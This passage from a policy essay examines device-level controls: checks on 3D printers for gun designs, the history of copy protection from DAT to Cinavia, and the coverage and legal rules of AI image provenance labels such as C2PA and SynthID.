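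How well detection works depends partly on which parts a law covers. A frame is fairly distinctive because it has to hold other parts in particular positions, while a plain tube has many uses. New York includes every major component, which makes detection harder. California's final text names guns and conversion devices, and a regulator there could begin with the most recognisable designs. That would produce fewer false positives, but people could still print the more ordinary-looking parts.

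### The case for blocking

California already allows only state-licensed manufacturers to make guns with 3D printers. Everytown argues that such laws prohibit and deter, while a check in the printer could stop the gun from being made. The California Police Chiefs Association also wants to act before someone makes a weapon and perhaps uses it. Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, told ABC7 New York that his state's law could be "a complete game changer".

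Everytown told the Judiciary Committee that police in Santa Rosa found an 18-year-old making guns in his apartment, less than two years after they arrested a 14-year-old for making one with a 3D printer. Everytown also described a man on probation for domestic violence. Investigators found 35 machine-gun conversion devices in his home and a printer still running in a closet. A block on the printer might have stopped the 14-year-old more easily than the man, who was apparently making the devices in quantity.

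The evidence on how many guns people print is less clear than the individual cases. *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, cites an Everytown analysis of data from twenty cities. According to the bill's author, the analysis found that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. That figure shows rapid growth but not how many guns were recovered, and it could be that large partly because the starting number was small.

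Official statistics mostly group 3D-printed guns with other "ghost guns", homemade weapons without serial numbers, many of them assembled from kits. Lieb reports that police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made crime guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The federal report did not specify how many were 3D-printed. In California, police recovered nearly 11,000 ghost guns in 2021, but the number fell by 23% over the next two years, according to the Public Safety Committee's analysis. Printed guns may have become more common while the total fell, but we can't tell from these figures.

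One of the bill's main examples also supports it less than it appears to. In a statement to both committees, Bauer-Kahan cited a raid in which Santa Rosa police seized three 3D printers and 167 guns. But 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers, which means they once had serial numbers and most were probably factory-made. A block in the printers would not have affected the factory-made guns.

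### What printer users would lose

Manufacturers are divided. ABC7 New York reported that legislators wrote the New York law with makers of 3D printers. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the association supports the legislation in both states, but that "it's not going to work" and is mostly a political statement. Decker expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere, and estimates that there are more than 3 million 3D printers in the world, up from about 30,000 in 2012. A ban on new sales would not change the printers people already own.

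Several aerospace suppliers opposed AB 2047 even though the June version had an exemption for their industry. The exemption applied only to printers that manufacturers sold exclusively to such companies. EFF points out that professionals and amateurs often use the same machines, so a business with an ordinary retail printer would not have been exempt. EFF also expects that manufacturers would charge more for the exempt models.

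The August amendments removed the industrial exemption. Fabbaloo noted that the large makers of industrial printers had been silent until then, presumably because they thought the bill did not affect them. The enacted law exempts only printers used exclusively to make props in the entertainment industry, although the Department of Justice can add exceptions. A printer that someone uses at home to make both costumes and spare parts does not qualify.

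According to 3D Printing Industry's *California bill targeting 3D printed firearms passes Assembly*, the hobbyist electronics seller Adafruit warned that the check could affect education, offline printing, small manufacturers and open-source firmware if it needs proprietary software or an internet connection. But a California teachers' union and the San Diego County School Board Association supported the bill.

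EFF and the coalition of technology and civil rights groups that opposed AB 2047 expected that owners would have to send every design to the manufacturer. This could expose plans for a medical device, equipment for a protest or a company's unreleased product. A detector in a slicer on the owner's computer might reduce this loss of privacy, but it would still need an up-to-date list of forbidden designs.

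*Why California's 3D Printer Bill Worries the Industry* reports that David Tobin, who led the campaign against AB 2047, objects that the bill regulates a tool instead of the crime. His objection is stronger for a 3D printer than for a machine sold to make guns, because most printer owners will never print a gun. But it is not decisive, since governments regulate many tools that people mostly use lawfully. Legislators still have to show that the check prevents enough harm to justify the burden on everyone else, and they can't estimate either the harm prevented or the burden without knowing the check's error rates.

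The Judiciary Committee's staff saw little conflict with the constitutional right to bear arms, because the bill regulated the sale of machines. They were less sure about free speech, since courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected expression. In a 2026 case about New Jersey's ban on distributing printable gun files, a federal appeals court held that a plaintiff must show that the code has an expressive purpose. Software that makes a printer reject certain designs seems mostly functional, but the staff called it "a new step" to limit machines that make much more than guns.

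### A comparison with DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar recognition problem. Many of them compare each order with genetic sequences from dangerous viruses and toxins before filling it. A 2025 study in the journal *Science* found that screening tools missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned, and that the tools improved after an update. This suggests that gun-part detection could be worth improving even if anyone can evade it at first. But a DNA company runs the check itself, so it can install an update at once, ask a customer about a doubtful order and have a specialist examine it. The owner of a 3D printer can keep trying different files at home without anyone else noticing.

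## Does a control fail once a few people get round it? The evidence from copy protection

Since the early 1990s, record companies and film studios have tried to make players and recorders refuse unauthorised copies. People found ways round most of these controls, yet some of the businesses that relied on them did very well. Copy protection, or DRM, therefore gives us the longest record of what happens to a check in a device after some users get past it.

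### Recorders that limited copying

Digital audio tape let people copy music without losing quality, and by the late 1980s record companies feared it would hurt their sales. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The act, contained in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, requires every digital audio recorder sold in the United States to include the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. It also bans devices and services whose main purpose is to get round the system, and requires manufacturers to pay a 2% royalty on each recorder.

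The recorder reads a code that shows a recording's copyright status and whether it is already a copy. The owner can copy an authorised recording, but the recorder will not copy that copy (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Suppose, for illustration, that everyone who has a recording makes copies for three friends. Without this check, one original leads to 3 copies in the first round, 9 in the second and 27 in the third, or 39 in total. With it, the friends cannot copy their copies, so there are only 3.

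The compromise covered only machines built to record audio. The act's definition of a digital musical recording leaves out objects that also hold computer programs. In 1999 a federal appeals court relied on that definition when it ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, did not have to include the system. By then people were copying CDs without having to break the control, because they used computers they already owned, which lacked it. The act did not require those computers to read the code.

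In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, Congress required new VHS recorders, from April 2000, to respond to a copy-control signal that studios added to their tapes. A recorder could refuse to record or make a badly distorted recording. The rule exempted professional machines. Unlike New York's law on 3D printers, it also exempted lawfully made second-hand machines.

The U.S. Code also bars studios from using the signal to stop people from taping ordinary free television. On subscription channels, studios must let viewers tape a programme but can block copies of that tape. This partly answers EFF's worry that a control will spread to new content, because the law that required the control also limited what it could block.

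Nobody can say how much copying the video rule prevented. Studios had started selling films on DVD in 1997, so the machines the rule covered were already becoming obsolete. The rule was also an exception to the DMCA's general provision that makers of electronics and computers need not design products to respond to any particular copy control.

### DVDs after their encryption was broken

The studios protected DVDs by contract. They scrambled the films with a system they developed in 1996 with electronics and computer companies, and only players with secret keys could unscramble them. According to the Second Circuit in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), manufacturers paid an administrative fee for the keys and had to keep them confidential and stop their products from sending the protected data to a recording device. No law obliged manufacturers to sign, but a player that couldn't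 play Hollywood films would have been hard to sell. The DMCA then made it illegal to supply tools for breaking the protection.

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online broke the encryption on DVDs. Johansen apparently wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player. He released a program that removed the protection, and by the end of the year hundreds of websites offered it. The studios asked many of them to take it down, but some refused. A federal court then barred Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. The appeals court upheld that order in 2001, when the program had been circulating for two years.

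DVDs kept selling after their encryption was broken. The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), an order from the US broadcasting regulator, cites an industry figure of $11.6 billion for DVD sales and rentals in 2002, compared with $9.3 billion for cinema tickets. The regulator concluded that the encryption was still an adequate "speed bump" for most consumers.

The sales figures are good evidence that a market can survive after its copy protection is broken, but weaker evidence that the encryption was protecting sales. Most people in 2002 had internet connections too slow to download films comfortably, so many customers would probably have kept buying and renting DVDs even without encryption.

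### The darknet argument

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers, writing for themselves and not for the company, explained why a control might be worth little after a single break. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share digital content with one another, from file-sharing programs to discs that friends pass around. They made three assumptions:

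1. Some users will obtain any widely distributed item in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy an item if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

If these are true, one failure is enough to defeat the protection. One person removes it from a film and shares the result, and everyone else can download an ordinary file. Designers of DRM try to ensure that breaking one player doesn't help anyone break another. DVD encryption didn't achieve this, a weakness Biddle and colleagues call "break-once, break everywhere". But even in a system without that weakness, someone who breaks one player can copy and share whatever it can play.

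When a few people get round copy protection, the effect depends on how easily copies spread. Even sophisticated DRM is useless if everyone interested can get a copy at once. Biddle and colleagues expected even weak DRM to be highly effective if users form small groups that never exchange anything with each other. Most cases fall between these extremes, and Biddle and colleagues called for measurements of how quickly copies spread.

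Biddle and colleagues also thought lawsuits had hurt file sharing more than any device had. Napster, the service that made file sharing popular in 1999, left the music on its users' computers but kept a central index. Once courts ordered it to block songs, its catalogue shrank and its users left. Later networks had no central index, but a small fraction of users supplied most of the files, so copyright owners could pursue those users. Biddle and colleagues expected that if the large networks closed, sharing would continue among friends, where it would be much harder to detect.

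An example with invented numbers shows the difference between controlling an act and controlling something people can copy. Suppose that 1,000 people want to do something a device forbids, and 50 of them (5%) can get past the control. If each person has to get past it without help, the control stops the other 950. Now suppose that they all want the same file and one of the 50 releases an unprotected copy. The control then stops only those of the other 950 who can't find that copy.

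| Share of the other 950 who can find the copy | People the control still stops |
|---|---|
| None | 950 |
| 10% | 855 |
| 50% | 475 |
| 90% | 95 |
| All | 0 |

If *N* people want the file, a share *c* of them can get past the control, and a share *r* of the rest can find an unprotected copy, then the control stops *N*(1 − *c*)(1 − *r*) people.

Once copies spread easily, making the control harder to break doesn't help much, and making the copies harder to find would help more. If each of the 50 skilled people has an independent 10% chance of sharing the file, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. If a better control halves their number to 25, the chance is still about 93%.

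The figure of 950 for separate acts also depends on the assumption that nobody can copy the workaround. Johansen's program let people with no special skill do what only experts could do before. EFF expects the same to happen with 3D printers. A manufacturer may be able to block a known workaround with an update, but it cannot recall a film people have already downloaded.

### Marks that players must obey

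Biddle and colleagues were especially doubtful about devices that look for a watermark and refuse to play marked copies. Such a device does less for its owner than a rival without the check, so they thought manufacturers were unlikely to adopt it widely unless the law required it. They also expected people to find ways to remove the marks, and predicted that detectors built into hardware, which customers expect to keep for years, would be useless within days.

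The FCC tried to make new receivers, including those in computers, recognise a simpler mark, the broadcast flag, which was a code that television stations could add to digital broadcasts. The receivers would have had to keep marked programmes from spreading freely over the internet, though viewers could still record them at home. The FCC admitted that the threat was not imminent, since by one estimate it could take four days to upload an hour of high-definition television. But it feared that without the flag, studios would keep their best programmes off free television.

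Critics objected that receivers already in use would ignore the flag and that people with some technical skill could build new ones that did the same. The FCC replied that no protection is immune to attack, and again pointed to DVDs. It also wanted to act while there were still few older receivers in people's homes.

The rule was due to take effect in July 2005, but the D.C. Circuit struck it down that May in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. The judges held that the FCC could regulate a receiver only while it was receiving a broadcast, and the flag applied afterwards. They did not consider whether the flag would have worked.

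The ruling allowed a rough test of the studios' warning. Full-power American stations finished switching to digital television in 2009 without the flag, and the networks went on broadcasting popular dramas and major sporting events in high definition. Some programmes have since moved to paid services, but those services also offered more money and more control over viewers' access, so piracy may not have been the reason. The flag could also have affected lawful users. A university library in North Carolina helped a professor put short, password-protected clips of a Spanish-language programme online for students. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, and the D.C. Circuit found a substantial probability that the flag would have prevented it.

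Cinavia is a better test of the darknet paper's prediction, because manufacturers did install it. It is an inaudible watermark that studios add to film soundtracks. When a Blu-ray player detects the mark in a copy that did not come from a licensed disc, it mutes the sound or stops the film. Manufacturers have to include this feature under the licence they need to play encrypted Blu-ray discs, though no law requires it. The requirement covers models submitted for approval after 1 February 2012.

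AnandTech's 2012 review *Cinavia DRM* tested the watermark on Sony's PlayStation 3. The console muted a copy of one Blu-ray film within a minute and a copy of another after more than 20 minutes. It stopped a noisy clip, probably recorded with a microphone in a cinema, within seconds. The same block applied to backups that owners had made of their own discs. Media players outside the licensing scheme had no detector and could play all of these copies.

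Biddle and colleagues were therefore wrong that only a law could spread such detectors. Verance, the maker, says on its page *Cinavia* that they are in more than 300 million devices. Biddle and colleagues were also too pessimistic about how quickly the mark would fail, since it still worked on ordinary copies in the 2012 tests. But they were right that people who wanted copies could get round it, and many only had to choose another player. Verance also says that Cinavia raises sales by more than 10%, but it gives no evidence and has an obvious interest in making the claim.

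Blu-ray shows how much continuing control such a system can need. AACS LA (2022), the body that licenses the disc encryption, can cancel a player's keys if someone publishes them, or if a court or the US National Security Agency orders it to. New discs then won't play on machines that still have those keys. If several products share a key, all of them may be affected, including those owned by customers who did nothing wrong.

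### What lawful supply did to copying

Biddle and colleagues advised companies to compete with free copies on convenience and low cost instead of adding more security. They reasoned that a song with restrictions is less attractive than a free copy without them, so a shop would probably earn more by selling unprotected songs.

Some direct evidence indicates that convenience matters. In December 2007 the television network NBC withdrew its programmes from Apple's iTunes store. Brett Danaher and three other economists compared illegal downloads of NBC's programmes with those of other networks, and estimated that the withdrawal raised demand for pirated NBC content by about 11%. There were roughly twice as many extra downloads as there had been iTunes purchases. When NBC returned the following September, piracy fell by less than it had risen, and the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.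 People who had learned to download illegally may have kept doing so.

Music companies eventually accepted part of the advice. By 2009 Apple was selling its whole music catalogue without DRM. Subscription streaming then replaced most downloads and now brings in more than half of recorded-music revenue. Subscribers can play almost any song at once, without searching for a file that may be mislabelled or infected. That convenience probably did more to reduce music copying than any check in a player. The size of the difference is hard to measure because lawsuits, phones and faster connections changed people's habits during the same years.

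Streaming does not show that DRM is pointless, because the large video services still encrypt their films and restrict which devices can play them. Subscribers mostly accept these restrictions because the service is convenient. The darknet paper was right that convenience matters but probably wrong that customers would generally reject protected content. Copies of popular films still leak, and a viewer who would need several subscriptions has a reason to look for them.

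This remedy has no obvious equivalent for most forbidden AI content. A studio can offer people a lawful way to watch the film they want, but there is no lawful substitute for a fake nude of a colleague when a man wants it precisely because she has not agreed to it.

### Which AI harms resemble copied films

Some AI harms closely fit the darknet argument. A fake sexual video of a celebrity, a convincing fake photograph of a politician or instructions for making a weapon can each interest thousands of strangers, and one copy can supply them all. A control that stops most people from generating such material may therefore have little effect on how many people see it. Images of child abuse also spread by copying, but each new viewer adds to the harm, so finding known copies on platforms remains useful even if others have already shared them.

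Making a fake nude of a private person differs from copying a film because a man who wants one of his colleague can't use a picture of another woman. A control that makes it difficult to create a new picture can therefore stop him even if other men get past it. But he can copy the tool, since an altered open-weight model works for everyone who downloads it, as Johansen's program did. A stranger on a forum can also make the picture for him. The control stops him only if he finds neither the tool nor someone to make the picture.

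Once someone has made a picture of a victim, it usually stays within a small audience, as Cui and colleagues observed on 4chan. By the darknet paper's reasoning, controls can work well when copies don't spread easily. But the victim's colleagues may be the only audience that matters to her, and one message can reach all of them.

Checks on printed guns are closer to Cinavia. People can copy the design file freely, but each gun still has to be printed. If the printer recognises the design and blocks it, having the file does not help, just as having a copied film did not help the owner of a compliant Blu-ray player. In both cases, people can still switch to a machine without the check.

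The 1992 recorder law resembles proposals for devices to act on information about whether AI made a file. The law forbids false codes but does not require anyone to encode a recording's copyright status. A device that relies on such information therefore depends on other people to supply it, and people can also sometimes remove AI watermarks.

None of these cases resembles phishing, because the darknet argument assumes that recipients want the content and will help spread it. A phishing email that succeeds against one company also doesn't automatically reach everyone else, although other attackers can copy the technique.

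### When deterring casual users is enough

The FCC's speed-bump argument suits a studio's aims. A studio loses money roughly in proportion to the number of customers who copy instead of paying, so it can tolerate some copying if most people find buying easier. The same reasoning applies to harms that add up one victim at a time. If 1,000 men each want a fake nude of a different woman and a control stops 950 of them, it spares 950 women, even though it does not protect the other 50 at all.

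A control that a few people can get round is unsuitable when one success is enough to defeat its purpose. If the purpose is to keep one dangerous set of instructions secret, stopping 950 of the 1,000 people who ask for it achieves little once one of the other 50 publishes it. The control may still give defenders some time.

Deterrence also works only if casual users cause much of the harm, which seems likely for undressing apps and less likely for organised counterfeiting. The DVD case doesn't help much in estimating the effect, because nobody measured how many people gave up copying a disc because of the encryption. A phone or app maker could measure something similar by introducing a control for randomly chosen users first and comparing how many people in each group went on to make or share forbidden images by other means.

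### What anti-circumvention law costs

Copyright owners wanted legal protection for their controls because they expected people to break them. The DMCA forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids supplying tools for doing so. In the DVD case, the law failed to remove the program from the internet, but it probably kept such programs out of ordinary shops and mainstream products, which is useful if the aim is to deter casual users.

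The law's exceptions for research are narrow. Someone studying encryption must first make a good-faith effort to get permission, and a court may consider whether that person has suitable training or experience. The exception for security testing applies only if the computer's owner or operator authorises the test. A researcher who wants to show that a manufacturer's control is weak may therefore need a lawyer before starting.

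Edward Felten, a computer science professor, led a team that defeated several audio watermarks in a challenge set by the music industry, including one from Verance, which later made Cinavia. According to AnandTech, Felten faced a threat of legal action if he discussed the results. The team eventually presented them at a security conference. Other researchers may have dropped similar projects without any public dispute, so the number of known threats is a poor measure of the law's effect.

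The ban can also obstruct repairs. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt people whom the ban prevents from making lawful use of copyrighted works, and has used this power to allow some repairs to cars and tractors. But under the U.S. Code these exemptions cover only the act of circumvention and are no defence for someone who supplies the tools. An owner may therefore be allowed to open a lock but unable to buy a tool that opens it. Congress addressed one such case in 2014 by letting phone owners ask somebody else to unlock their phones so that they could connect to another network.

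The DMCA would not automatically protect a check for gun parts or nudity, because such a check does not guard a copyrighted work the way DVD encryption does. A manufacturer could still argue that the check is part of the device's copyrighted software, and that anyone who unlocks that software breaks the law. Legislators who require a check could prevent this dispute by expressly permitting people to test it, publish its weaknesses and repair the device. They could still ban the sale of products whose main purpose is to disable the check, which would preserve most of the deterrent effect on casual users.

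## Does the control reach enough of the content? Labels on platforms and in browsers

A licence obliges makers of Blu-ray players to build in a Cinavia detector, but no comparable licence exists for AI labels. For a viewer to see an AI label, the company that runs the generator has to mark the picture, every program that later handles the file has to leave the mark intact, and a platform, browser or phone has to find the mark and display the label. These are usually different companies, and until recently most of them took part voluntarily.

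Labels are supposed to keep people from mistaking AI-made pictures for photographs, so their value depends heavily on how many AI-made pictures are labeled when people see them.

### How a label should travel

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, oversees the C2PA standard for signed records, which products usually call Content Credentials. An image generator's record states that AI made the picture, and software that opens the file can use the signature to check whether anyone has changed the picture or the record since.

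The signature shows who vouched for the record, but not whether the record is true. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of these methods, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that viewers still have to decide whether they trust the signer. Microsoft helped found the coalition, so the study's frankness about the standard's weaknesses is useful.

Google has added its SynthID watermark to more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao also use SynthID. OpenAI adopted it in May 2026 and uses it alongside Content Credentials, which it has attached to its images since 2024.

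Content Credentials and SynthID fail in different circumstances. Content Credentials can hold a detailed history, but apps often strip them and screenshots don't keep them. If someone edits the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the signature no longer matches. SynthID carries much less information but is harder to lose by accident. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the watermark usually survives resizing, recolouring and compression, though a long series of changes may make it undetectable. Very simple images and very small edits may not have enough detail to hold it.

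Young and colleagues recommend linking watermarks to Content Credentials. The watermark would carry an identification number, and a platform that received a picture without its Content Credentials could use the number to find a stored copy of them. This could repair much of the accidental loss, but somebody has to keep the stored copies, and Young and colleagues think more research is needed to decide whether to keep them in one central collection or many separate ones. Software would also have to support the system. Google's Gemini app, for example, does not read Content Credentials stored separately from the file.

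Deliberate removal is harder to deal with. Rescorla reports that people have already found ways to remove SynthID and similar watermarks, and that there are theoretical reasons to doubt that an unremovable watermark is possible. Other companies' marks may be weaker. Constantin reports that in July 2026 Reuters found that Meta's checking tool missed some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. In August Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six and fooled five of them.

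### Which phones and browsers can read a label

Phones have become better at adding marks than at reading them. WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) describes how Apple has added both SynthID and Content Credentials to AI images since version 27.2 of the iPhone's software, released in autumn 2026. Every picture from Apple's image generator gets the SynthID watermark, and so do photographs that the owner extends or reframes with AI. The tool for erasing unwanted objects adds it only after larger changes. But the iPhone's Photos app can't detect the watermark, so an owner who wants to check a picture has to upload it to a Google website.

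The Google Messages app on Android can now display Content Credentials. To see them, users have to press and hold the picture, open its information page and look for an entry on how it was made (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). A picture without Content Credentials has no such entry.

Rescorla wrote in July 2026 that no web browser checked or displayed C2PA data. Chrome can look for the watermark, but users have to request the check for a particular file, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Engadget's *Google's Circle to Search feature* reported in May that Google had promised to bring Content Credentials to Chrome and Google Search in the "coming months". It is unclear whether Chrome has them yet. Adobe's *Chrome browser extension overview* describes an extension that people can install to see Content Credentials on websites that don't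 display them.

All of these tools work only if the viewer asks a question or installs something. They may be very useful to someone who already suspects a picture, but a convincing fake doesn't arouse suspicion. Constantin reports that Google's checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome handle more than a million requests a day. At exactly a million a day, checking each of the 180 billion marked images and videos once would take almost 500 years. Most of them don't need checking, but the comparison suggests that labels will reach most viewers only if software checks for marks automatically.

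Google opened its detector website to everyone in October 2026, after more than a year in which only journalists, researchers and other media professionals could use an early version. The website can recognise SynthID marks from several companies, which improves coverage. But a public detector also helps people trying to remove a watermark, because they can use it to check whether they have succeeded. Young and colleagues therefore recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks in one picture, before a company opens its detector to the public. Google requires users of the website to sign in, and the Gemini app limits each person to about ten image checks a day. These limits would probably deter casual attempts, but not a group with many accounts.

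### How much platforms actually label

Viewers who don't ask for a label are most likely to see one on the platform itself. Several large platforms promised in 2024 to label AI-made content, and journalists have since posted some to test them.

In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials naming Sora, and posted it on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real. Viewers had to click to find the notice in the video's description, and it called the clip "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI. None of the platforms kept the Content Credentials, so a viewer who downloaded the clip could not use them to check its origin.

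One clip can show that a system fails but not how often. Indicator ran a much larger test at about the same time, posting 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators. The companies that responded did not dispute the results.

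Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the content Indicator posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

Some of the failures began with the companies that made the AI tools. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai website, even though it helps to run the organisation behind them. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item made with OpenAI's models, as IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted in its summary of the audit. If the test items were divided about equally among OpenAI, Google and Meta, LinkedIn and Pinterest would score 67% by labelling everything from OpenAI and Google and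 nothing from Meta.

YouTube's result is harder to excuse. It labelled all the OpenAI items, so its failures must have involved videos and images from Google and Meta. Because Google owns YouTube, it can label the output of its own generators there without waiting for anyone else to adopt a standard.

Technical difficulty seems to explain only part of this. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that disclosure is "not the highest priority for platforms". Low priority could explain why the same platform labels one company's pictures reliably and misses another's, but so could ordinary delays in connecting several systems.

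These audits are an imperfect measure of coverage. A few hundred posts from test accounts may not resemble what ordinary people share, and the results depended partly on the device used for uploading. The audits also predate OpenAI's and Apple's adoption of SynthID, so platforms that check for the watermark could do better now. But the testers posted fresh files directly from well-known generators, whereas many pictures on social media have already passed through a messaging app, an editing program or a screenshot and would be harder to recognise.

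### From marked pictures to labelled ones

Coverage shrinks at each step between the generator and the viewer. Suppose, using invented rates, that generators mark 60% of AI images, half of those marks survive until a platform examines the file, and platforms show viewers half of the surviving marks. Out of 1,000 AI images, 600 start with a mark, 300 still have it when they reach the platform, and 150 get a label. Coverage is 15%, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

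The share of AI images that end up with a label is *m* × *s* × *d*, where *m* is the share that generators mark, *s* is the share of those marks that survive, and *d* is the share of surviving marks that platforms display.

| What changes | Images marked | Marks that survive | Surviving marks shown | AI images with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Generators mark every image | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
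| Platforms show every surviving mark | 60% | 50% | 100% | 30% |
| Every mark survives and platforms show them all | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Platforms can do a lot to increase the number of images labeled, because they control the display and remove some of the marks themselves when they process uploads. But even if platforms preserved and read every mark, they could label at most 60% of the images this way, because the other 40% never had one.

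Indicator's audits covered only tools from large companies, so the labelling rates they found are too high for AI content as a whole. If such tools made 60% of the AI images on a platform and everything else went unlabelled, a score of 67% would mean that about 40% of all AI images there had a label. Instagram's score of 14% would mean that less than 9% did.

The average may also overstate how often deceptive images are labeled, because a person who wants to deceive can choose a downloaded model that adds no mark. If only 10% of deceptive images started with a mark and the other rates stayed the same, 2.5% of them would reach viewers with a label. Raising the overall share of images that reach viewers with a label from 15% to 30% would change very little for someone determined to deceive.

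Labels work better against deception that the picture's maker did not intend. Suppose someone uses an ordinary app to make an AI picture of a flooded city as a joke, and strangers pass it on as news. The picture probably has a mark because its maker had no reason to avoid one, and the people who share it may believe it. A label on each copy could correct them. Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage found that labelling content as AI-generated was effective at informing people that it was fake, according to the Washington Post.

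Viewers may also draw conclusions from a missing label. If 200 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-made and labels cover 15% of those, 30 pictures get a label, and 170 of the remaining 970 (17.5%) are AI-made. An unlabelled picture is then only slightly more likely to be genuine than one chosen at random from the feed. With 90% coverage, only 20 of the 820 unlabelled pictures (2.4%) would be AI-made, and trusting them would be fairly reasonable. But viewers would then trust the 20 fakes too, and many of those would come from people who had avoided the marks on purpose.

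### What the laws require

Lawmakers no longer rely on companies' promises, but they disagree about which companies should do what. The main rules differ most in what they require of platforms.

| Place | Start of the main duties | What platforms must do |
|---|---|---|
| China | September 2025 | Look for marks and label content as AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected to be |
| India | February 2026 | Ask uploaders whether content is synthetic, check their answers and label it |
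| European Union | August 2026 | No general duty to label users' posts |
| California | January 2027 | Show provenance data to users and avoid removing it |

China's 2025 labelling measures place the heaviest duties on platforms. Generators must put a hidden record in the file's data and, in many cases, add a visible label. A platform that finds the record must tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If there is no record but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform must label it as possibly AI-made. If there is no record or declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI. This last category could cover pictures from models that add no marks, but only if the platform has a classifier that can recognise them.

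India's 2026 rules rely more on the uploader. Large social media platforms have to ask users whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answers. A platform can then label an unmarked picture if the user is honest about it, but if the user lies, the platform still has to recognize the picture as synthetic.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they did so, with exceptions. These duties began in August 2026, but an amendment that summer gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The EU is mainly trying to raise *m* in the calculation above, though a platform can still receive a correctly marked picture and show it without a label.

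California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, fills that gap. From January 2027, search engines and social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users must check for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. They must tell users when the data indicates that AI made or substantially altered something, and let users inspect it. They also may not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible. The law therefore affects both *s* and *d*. It doesn't require platforms to recognise AI content that arrives without provenance data, so a picture that lost its data in a messaging app could lawfully go unlabelled.

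From January 2027, the same law also bars sites that host AI models for download from knowingly offering generators that fail to add the disclosures California requires. This could increase the share of pictures from open-weight models that are marked, at least among people who use the models unmodified. From 2028, the law requires makers of new cameras, phones and recorders sold in the state to let users include provenance data in what they capture.

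David Evan Harris, who helped write California's original AI transparency law, told Indicator that its March results showed that voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is a little too strong, since platforms improved between the two audits, before most of these duties began. A third audit in the spring of 2027, using the same mix of tools, could show whether California's platform duty makes a clear difference. Including files that had gone through messaging apps would make the audit more informative, because the law might raise the score on fresh uploads but do much less for those files.

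### Labels on genuine photographs

A wrong or misleading label can harm the person who posted a genuine picture. Google's detector reports that a file "was made or edited with Google AI", whether the scene was invented or the owner of a real photograph used AI to change it. In 2024 photographers complained that Instagram had put "Made with AI" on real photographs after minor retouching, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The mark may have been technically correct in such cases, but the label still misled many viewers.

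Young and colleagues also warn of what they call reversal attacks, in which somebody makes a genuine picture appear synthetic or a synthetic one appear genuine. The first kind could help a politician dismiss an authentic recording. As a partial defence, they recommend that verification sites show which parts of a picture were edited and, when possible, a small copy of the original. A viewer could then see, for example, that AI had removed a lamp post from the background but had not changed the people.

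Their other recommendation is to consider showing the public only results that software can confirm with high confidence. Google already does something like this in Gemini, which may reject Content Credentials from products outside an approved list. This should reduce wrong labels, but it also reduces coverage, because an older or unapproved record may still be accurate. A platform might reasonably require less confidence for an unobtrusive link to the file's history than for a prominent warning.

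Rescorla prefers signing genuine content. The incentives are better, because a news agency wants people to see its signature, and anyone who removes it only makes the picture less credible. One agency's signatures can also be useful while most other photographs have none, provided that readers' software displays them. A system that warns of fakes needs far wider coverage before people can rely on it.

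Cameras are the weak point. In July 2026 iPhones did not sign ordinary photographs, and of Google's phones only the latest, the Pixel 10, did. Rescorla expects dedicated attackers to extract the signing keys from some devices and use them to give AI-made pictures valid signatures. Young and colleagues think signatures from a conventional offline camera can't support high confidence unless the maker protects the keys in secure hardware. The latest version of the C2PA standard distinguishes devices by security level, but viewers will benefit only if platforms find a way to show the difference.

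### Recognising AI music without marks

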